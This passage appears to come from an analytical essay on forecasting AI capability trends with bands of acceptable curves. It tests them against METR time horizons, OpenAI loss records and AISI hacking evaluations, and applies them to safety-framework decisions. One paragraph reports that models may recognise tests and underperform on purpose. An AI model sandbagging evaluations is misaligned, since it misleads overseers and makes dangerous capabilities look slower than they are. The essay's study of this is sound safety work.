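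The team's success is compatible with the wide band that Mlodozeniec and Frei found for Delphi, because one curve in a wide band can happen to pass very close to the true value. Suppose the band had extended 5% either side of the true loss, with predictions spread evenly across it. A curve picked at random would have come within 0.2% of the true loss about 4% of the time. The forecast is therefore reasonable evidence that the team knew something that closeness of fit doesn't capture, perhaps because it had designed a training recipe to work consistently across model sizes. That could justify a narrower band for the next Delphi model, but would hardly justify one for a developer who changes the recipe.

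One success also can't show how often such forecasts fail. The team has since registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for another run of 10²³ operations, using a model with 129 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active at once. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the actual loss was lower. That is still a forecast error, and only a band stated in advance could show whether it was larger than expected.

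Predicting loss accurately is also not enough to predict capability. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) applied the team's two-step method, from compute to loss to score, to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When fitted to Delphi's own small runs, the method predicted scores near zero and was wrong by 16 to 24 percentage points. Another version fitted the S-shaped curve between loss and score well but still predicted poorly. The largest model lies near the steepest part of that curve, where a small error in loss causes a large error in score.

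### METR's seven-month doubling time

METR's original report in March 2025 found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 50 minutes, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but it had only six data points.

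At the time, a forecaster could have turned those statements into a band by starting from 50 minutes in February 2025 and accepting every doubling time from three to seven months. The lower edge of this band is the original seven-month trend. The table compares the band with METR's later estimates.

| System | Release | Band, hours | METR's estimate, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 2.3 |
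| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.0 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 to 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 to 11.5 | about 12 |

All four systems reached the seven-month line's values early, by about 5, 3, 9 and 16 months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds smaller gaps of one to three months for four systems from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its curve must run higher than a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A hindcast therefore has to fix both the starting level and the slope in advance.

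Until late 2025, measurement error could have explained the line's misses. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 began at 1 hour 49 minutes, just below the line. For Claude Opus 4.6, the line gave 2.6 hours, but METR's interval began at 5.3 hours. That result is strong evidence against the line. The wider band did much better, containing three of the four estimates. The fourth was just above its upper edge, well within measurement error. But the comparison covers only four systems, which two companies released within six months, and the last estimate comes from METR's enlarged task set.

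The faster trend in METR's January 2026 revision has also matched later results well so far. Starting from the revised 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 131 days gives 7.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is within METR's interval for that model. It gives 36 hours by late November 2026, close to the 40 hours that Faisal reported for leading systems that month. Kinniment and colleagues had changed the tasks by then, so this agreement may be partly a coincidence.

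Later results also contradict at least some forecasts of a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February 2026 and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point, where it starts to slow. A symmetrical S-shaped curve can at most double after its inflection point. If they fitted the time horizon in minutes, and their highest value was about that of Claude Opus 4.5, the ceiling would be 11 hours at most. METR's figures have passed 11 hours, so a forecaster can reject the curve. An S-shaped curve with a much higher ceiling could still fit.

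### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 is the hardest of the three tests. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises the losses given in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain found a break in the trend, after which the loss fell by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. By late November, nine months after the break, the loss on the new trend was about 0.10 lower than on the old one. At the old pace, a fall of that size would have taken more than four years.

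Most curves fitted to the data through 2025 could not have reached a loss of 0.76 this soon. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A straight line that starts from 0.91 and falls by 0.022 a year takes nearly seven years to reach 0.76. A curve that levels off takes longer or never reaches it. A quadratic would probably have curved upward, because loss fell quickly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and slowly afterwards.

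A band that allowed for the scatter among individual models might have contained the first results after the change. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, from 2026, so a band wide enough to include GPT-4.5 would also have included GPT-5.5. Later models such as GPT-6.2 would probably have fallen outside it.

Only a band that included curves with a break, a sudden change of slope, could plausibly have contained the later results. Data up to 2025 can't determine the size of a break in 2026, so the forecaster would have had to make an assumption about it. Suppose they gave a break a 20% chance each year and sampled the new pace uniformly on a logarithmic scale, from a tenth to ten times the old pace. Only about 1 draw in 220 would have shown the loss falling as far by late November as it actually did. The full range of draws would have contained the result, but a 95% range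 would not.

Beven and Binley recognised in 1992 that prediction limits assume a model's future errors will resemble its past ones. Until 2025, OpenAI's models scattered on both sides of a slowly falling line. In 2026 they fell further and further below it, and a forecaster could not have foreseen this from the size of the earlier errors.

A break in the trend over time might still be predictable from training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against compute instead of date. If OpenAI greatly increased its training compute in 2026, much of the fall in loss might follow an ordinary scaling law. A forecaster would then have needed to predict the increase in compute rather than a change in how models learn.

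### A Bayesian rival to GLUE

A forecaster can also use a neural network to account for many possible curves. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Dongwoo Lee and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some have up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The researchers trained a network on 1.6 million examples to predict the later part of a curve from the earlier part. Given the start of a real curve, the network produces a probability distribution for each later point in a single step.

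The curve generator replaces the shapes and parameter ranges used in GLUE. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the method can never reject every curve, and the forecaster can't list the curves behind a prediction.

Lee and colleagues tested the network on more than 300 real curves, hiding the later part of each. They measured calibration, which is how closely a band's stated confidence matches the share of results that fall inside the band. The table gives the mean squared difference between the two (lower is better) for the network and for the best of six other Bayesian methods.

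| Curves | Network | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Language tasks and small language models | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| ColPret, a collection of language model results | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall again | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The network had the best calibration on three of the four groups, but its absolute calibration is harder to judge. The square root of 0.062 is about 0.25, which suggests that stated confidence and observed frequency typically differed by about 25 percentage points. But if the researchers scored each curve separately, even an ideal method would score above zero, because it tends to hit or miss neighbouring points on a curve together. If it always did so, a perfectly calibrated method would still average 0.167.

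Including breaks in the artificial curves improved the probability forecasts on three of the four groups. But if the known part of a curve ends in a fall, the training examples never contain a later break. Lee and colleagues left these breaks out because "almost anything could happen" after an unexpected break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too uncertain. The network's sharper forecasts therefore depend on the trend continuing. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly at the end of 2025, and a network trained this way would very probably have extended the slow fall and missed the acceleration, as most GLUE bands would have.

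### When a result falls outside the band

Before changing any curve, the forecaster should check the new result and the old data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each one is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. Correcting for this would make the fall in loss before 2026 steeper and the acceleration smaller, but it couldn't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text.

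Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, can help explain the break in OpenAI's. A fault in OpenAI's test data would be less likely if both curves broke at the same date, while different dates would suggest a cause within one company.

If the result passes these checks, the forecaster should reject the curves it contradicts and recalculate the band from the rest. The rejected curves might include the seven-month line for time horizons or the S-shaped curve with a low ceiling. If the result contradicts every curve, the forecaster needs a curve with a new shape and should publish the failure of the old ones.

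The new shape may be a break in the trend, but a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the extra parameter this adds can end up just fitting the last point. The forecaster should therefore look for several results on the new trend, a cause that would explain the date of the break, or the same break in another measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, possibly because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

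A break in the trend of leading systems can also come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's speed-up may have come from methods that OpenAI had adopted earlier. A forecaster who treated the two breaks as evidence that the whole field keeps accelerating would then be counting one cause twice.

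What happens after the break depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and its spare computing power at once. In that case, the fast fall in loss could end when OpenAI has caught up. If AI systems are speeding up the research instead, the fast fall could continue. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, the loss would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the new pace and in more than three years at the old one. With so few results since the break, a forecaster should keep both possibilities in the band.

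Loosening the threshold until the band contains the new result is the weakest response. If the forecaster keeps a straight line through the middle of OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025, the line must fall by about 0.06 a year instead of 0.022 to reach the level of late November 2026. It then misses both ends of the old record by about 0.06 more than before. A threshold loose enough to accept this line also accepts its mirror image across the original line, which rises by about 0.02 a year and predicts that new models get worse. The wider band contains the new result but no curve with the right shape, and if loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, even the band's lowest line will soon be too high again. If the forecaster loosened the threshold after every miss, no result could count against the method.

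## Using the band to forecast dangerous capabilities

Developers and regulators have the most practical need for forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The frameworks also describe the safeguards that should be in place when a model reaches a threshold. (GLUE's acceptability threshold is a different thing, and determines which curves pass.) Safeguards take time to build and test, so a developer has to start work before any model reaches the capability threshold. Regulators have to judge whether developers started early enough.

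### What the law and the frameworks require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, require each company that signs to define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. The company must then forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A GLUE band of crossing dates would fit this description well.

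The Code also requires a safety margin when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it proceeds. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or define "soon", so two companies with the same band could act at very different times and both comply.

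The experts who led the drafting worried that the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, lacked staff to follow frontier AI developments. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they recommended a foresight unit. Without one, the Office can check that a forecast lists its assumptions, but may struggle to tell whether the band should have been wider.

Anthropic's framework has moved away from fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company at first promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that version of the framework in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

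One of Anthropic's thresholds depends directly on a forecast. The company counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day before telling investors, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the one made to investors without seeing the forecast.

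A doubled rate of progress is also hard to detect in a short record. In the fictional record of five time horizons, the quadratics that pass the 0.99 threshold have paces from 1.2 to 2.4 doublings a year at the last observation, so even data this tidy are compatible with paces that differ by a factor of two.

OpenAI's recent decisions have depended more on tests of a particular model. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model Astra and was slowing its development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected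 systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI sensibly acted before it was certain, but less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the conclusion, so a forecast is useful here only if it gives more notice.

*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a September update that adds an earlier warning level, placing "tracked" tiers below the critical levels for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon against both the tracked and critical levels. Google had withheld the model from the public over safety concerns, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026).

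### How fast hazardous skills are growing

Hacking has some of the best recent trend data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 8 months. Three months later, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above both trends.

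Going from 16 minutes to 68 hours takes eight doublings, or 5.3 years at the November pace and 3.1 years at the February pace. AISI also recalculated the February figure with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 2.7 to 3.3 years for all eight doublings. This narrow range covers only the effect of removing one point from an exponential curve. It doesn't cover the possibility that the exponential is wrong, and results from the next two models suggested that it might be. AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction".

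Other measurements also show faster growth. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months for models released since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

AISI's tasks are now too easy to be used to extend the trend. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has therefore built harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol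 never did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the range, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. The article also reports a misconfiguration, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the change from no successes to success in every completed run.

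A forecaster could not have predicted that change from the test's results, because a curve fitted to repeated failures predicts another failure. Counting the steps each model completes is more useful. On an earlier range with 32 steps, AISI recorded the average number completed, which can rise for some time before any model finishes.

Many other hazards are harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. A forecaster in another field may have only a few indirect measurements, so the choice of curves and acceptance threshold will matter even more.

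### When the fictional trend reaches the danger level

Suppose a developer decides that a system becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 12 doublings, or about 68 hours. The last of the five observations was 8.8 doublings, or 446 minutes. The best straight line reaches 12 doublings about 1.6 years after that observation. All the straight lines that pass the 0.99 threshold reach 12 doublings between 1.3 and 2.0 years after it, a window of about eight months.

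The developer learns much less from the quadratics. The fastest acceptable one reaches 12 doublings after 1.1 years and the best one after 1.8 years, but some never do. For example, the curve with a = 4.99, b = 1.93 and c = −0.185 narrowly passes the acceptability threshold. It peaks at about 10.4 doublings, or 22 hours, a little over three years after the last observation. It never reaches 12, even if the forecaster holds it level after the peak.

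If all acceptable quadratics have equal weight, 27% have reached the danger level after 1.5 years, 60% after two years and 86% after three. About 7% never reach it. Treating these shares as probabilities is a further assumption.

A lower warning level gives a more useful forecast. Every acceptable quadratic reaches 10 doublings, about 17 hours, between three and 23 months after the last observation, so a developer with a tracked tier at that level could prepare for that window. Reaching the tier would also provide new data, which could rule out some of the slowest or fastest curves before the decision about 12 doublings.

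### Three rules for choosing a date

To use the band to make a decision, the developer needs a rough idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that running the safeguards for a year before they are needed is a loss of one unit, that a year of danger without safeguards is a loss of K units, and that the developer plans four years ahead.

The simplest rule is to have the safeguards ready by the earliest crossing in the band. That date is 1.07 years after the last observation, whatever the value of K. If the accepted curves include the true curve, the safeguards will be ready in time.

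A developer can instead minimise the average cost, using the weights as probabilities. Waiting one more day saves a day's cost if the danger hasn't arrived, but costs K times as much if it has. The best date is therefore when the share of the weight that has already crossed reaches

P = 1/(1 + K)

If K is 9, the developer should act when 10% of the weight has crossed, which happens after 1.29 years.

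The third option, the minimax regret rule, doesn't use the weights. It picks the date whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss from a decision and the loss from the best decision the developer could have made knowing the future. The worst cases are that the danger comes at the earliest crossing and that it doesn't come within four years. With K = 9, the regrets in these two cases are equal at 1.36 years.

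The table shows the cost of each rule in three possible futures, in years of unneeded safeguards.

| Rule | Safeguards ready | Danger after 1.07 years | Danger after 1.59 years | No danger within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest crossing | 1.07 years | 0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Weighted probability | 1.29 years | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Minimax regret | 1.36 years | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The dates differ by less than four months, partly because the plan covers only four years. With a ten-year plan, the regret for unneeded safeguards can be much larger, and the minimax date moves to 1.96 years, later than the best line's crossing. That would be a strange choice for a serious danger. The other two dates don't move. A developer who can switch the safeguards off when progress slows has less to regret, so the minimax rule needs a realistic limit on how long a mistake would last.

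All three dates are deadlines for finishing the safeguards. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer must start within about four months of the last observation under the earliest-crossing rule, or within about six and a half months under the weighted rule.

The cost ratio, K, is harder to estimate than the dates, though some costs are known. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If that applied to everything a developer ran, setting K = 9 would mean treating a year without monitoring as a loss of 1.8 times the developer's yearly computing bill. Damage to hospitals or power grids could exceed that, but much of it would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose a lower K than a regulator would.

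Safeguards at one company also have a limited effect once others catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months. Users can often remove these models' safeguards. Protecting a closed model might therefore help for only months, and part of the warning time is better spent fixing the systems that attackers would target.

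### Should high stakes loosen the acceptability threshold?

Forecasters have a reasonable case for accepting more curves when the forecast concerns a danger. Rejecting a correct curve that rises quickly could leave people unprotected, while keeping a wrong one might only cause a company to build safeguards too soon. A forecaster who sets a strict threshold also relies on old, imprecise measurements to rule out curves, and those measurements may be too weak to do so.

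The table shows how much the threshold changes the crossing dates for quadratics, counted in years from the last observation.

| Acceptability threshold | Earliest crossing | 10% have crossed | Latest crossing | Never cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.12 | never | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.29 | never | 7% |
| 0.995 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 3.76 | none |

With the threshold at 0.995, the forecaster can report that the danger will arrive within four years. Lowering it to 0.98, with the same data and the same type of curve, widens the forecast to anything from next year to never. A minister deciding whether to fund better defences would learn little from the wider forecast, and whoever sets the threshold can choose between the two forecasts.

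A loose threshold isn't reliably cautious, because it admits slow curves as well as fast ones. Lowering it from 0.995 to 0.98 brings the earliest crossing forward by almost five months, but also reduces the share of curves that cross within two years from 65% to 57%. A company could cite the earliest date to justify stricter safeguards, or cite the 18% of curves that never reach the danger level to justify waiting.

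### Keeping the evidence and the costs apart

One solution is to set the acceptability threshold from the evidence alone and account for the consequences of mistakes in the decision rule. The forecaster would justify the threshold using measurement accuracy and hindcasts, and the developer or regulator would then choose K. Two people who disagree about how much harm an attack would do could still use the same band.

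In the fictional record, at the 0.99 threshold, someone with K = 1 would act after 1.82 years, someone with K = 9 after 1.29 years, and someone with K = 99 after 1.13 years. If the person with K = 9 loosened the threshold to 0.98 out of caution and kept the same rule, they would act after 1.12 years, about the same as if K had risen from 9 to 99. Readers of the forecast would see a small change in the threshold, with no sign that it had about the same effect as valuing the harm eleven times as highly. The forecaster would also have counted the same harm twice, once in the threshold and again in K.

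The separation can't be complete, because five observations don't determine the right threshold. A forecaster could defend 0.98 or 0.995 without considering costs. With K = 9, those thresholds give decision dates about four months apart, whereas changing K from 1 to 99 moves the date by about eight months. Disagreement about costs would therefore probably matter more here than the choice of threshold, but the forecaster can still report the decision date for several thresholds. If those dates were further apart, that would be a good reason to collect more data before arguing about K.

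The weighted rule also depends on weights that the data barely determine. Giving half the weight to straight lines and half to quadratics moves the date for K = 9 only from 1.29 to 1.34 years. But neither shape allows for a sudden break in the trend, like the one in OpenAI's loss record, and no value of K can make up for a fast curve that is missing from the band.

The separation still seems the better policy because it makes the value placed on harm visible, so elected officials or boards can debate that value without understanding curve fitting.

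### Errors that run in one direction

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often biased low because evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do, which they call under-elicitation. AISI limits each hacking task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this limit understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved it on every attempt when the limit was removed.

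The effect can be large. In the study that found the 5.7-month doubling time, researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, and its 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Since they reran only the failures, part of the gain may come from the second try. Without adjusting for that, the rise is about 1.8 doublings. If tests had understated every system in the fictional record by that much, the best line would reach the danger level after 0.7 years instead of 1.6, and the earliest crossing would come after about four and a half months.

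A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on awareness of evaluations and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. More attempts don't correct this error, because the model can underperform every time. The error may also grow as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

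Other errors make models look more capable than they would be in practice. AISI's two earlier ranges simulated small networks without defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network. A real attack may face people who notice it and respond. Zero Energy, a simulated company, was better protected. Two models still broke in every time, but this doesn't show how well they would do against a staffed security team.

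The danger level also depends on the required success rate. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, and that if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model could appear to have a 99% time horizon of zero. Some dangers don't require such reliability. Claude Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that failures didn't alert the defenders. A danger level based on 80% or 99% reliability could therefore be too high for attacks that someone can easily repeat.

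Limits of acceptability can allow for one-sided errors, but setting them separately for each system can also admit unwanted curves. With limits of ±0.3 doublings around every observation, the accepted quadratics reach the danger level after 1.14 years at the earliest. If the forecaster raises each upper limit by one doubling to allow for under-elicitation, the earliest crossing moves to 0.51 years, as intended. But the wider limits also admit curves that peak within six months and never come near the danger level, because separate limits allow for tests that understated the middle systems but not the latest ones.

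A shared correction works better if the same cause makes the results understate every system's ability. The forecaster tests each curve together with one possible understatement, between zero and one doubling, that applies to all the systems. The earliest crossing then comes at 0.76 years, and the correction adds no new slow curves. If evaluators have become better at eliciting ability, the oldest results are the most understated and true progress has been slower than it looks. If new models gain most from large token budgets, as AISI found, progress has been faster than it looks. The forecaster can cover both cases by letting the correction drift over time. If a model is suspected of hiding its ability, using its result only as a lower limit is safer.

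A developer can use the same quantities to set the safety margin in the EU Code. Suppose it allows 1.8 doublings for under-elicitation and about one more for the rise in the best line during the six months between assessments. The warning level would then be about 9.3 doublings, or 10 hours, instead of 68 hours. The best line reaches that level about ten weeks after the last observation. A margin that seems small in doublings can therefore use up most of the warning time, so the developer should calculate this effect before adopting the margin.

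### When no acceptable curve is left

A strict threshold can reject every model, as 0.999 does in the fictional record. Beven and Binley have asked whether it is ethical to base a decision on models that have already failed. For a dangerous capability, using such a model without saying that it failed would be hard to defend, because people would be relying on a date from a curve that the forecaster knows doesn't describe the past.

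But the developer can't always wait for a better model before deciding. It can publish the failure and use rules that don't need a crossing date, such as having safeguards ready before the next large training run, or whenever tests can't rule out the dangerous ability. OpenAI's decision to slow down Astra in August 2026 followed the second of these rules.

Rejected curves still have a limited use as stress tests. If a rejected curve reaches the danger level in eight months, a developer can ask whether it could cope with that, and prepare if doing so would take little money or effort. The developer should label the date as an invented scenario and give it no weight in the forecast. Otherwise, anyone unhappy with the accepted curves could bring back a rejected one that supported their view.

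### What a published forecast should disclose

A reader can judge a forecast of a dangerous capability only if the forecaster publishes:

- the data, the date on which the record ends, and every system left out, with the reason
- the conditions of the tests, including the token budget, the tools, whether safeguards were off, and any correction for under-elicitation or easy tasks
- the danger level, the success rate it assumes, and why that level is dangerous
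- the curve shapes tried, including those that failed, and the range allowed for each parameter
- the acceptability threshold, who set it and when, and the crossing dates under a stricter and a looser one
- the weights, and the share of accepted curves that never reach the danger level
- the decision rule, the cost ratio, the planning period and the time needed to build the safeguards
- how earlier forecasts by the same group compared with later results
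- which future results would make the forecaster reject the accepted curves

The EU Code already covers some of this. Companies that sign must explain their safety margins to the AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. They normally give the Office the full reports and publish summaries only where necessary. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions.

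Some secrecy is justified because a detailed hacking or biology task could help an attacker, but a list of scores, curve shapes and crossing dates is much less likely to. Developers can therefore usually keep the tasks private, publish the calculation, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the scores are real. This check matters most when the developer sets the threshold, because a later crossing date allows the developer to postpone costly safeguards.
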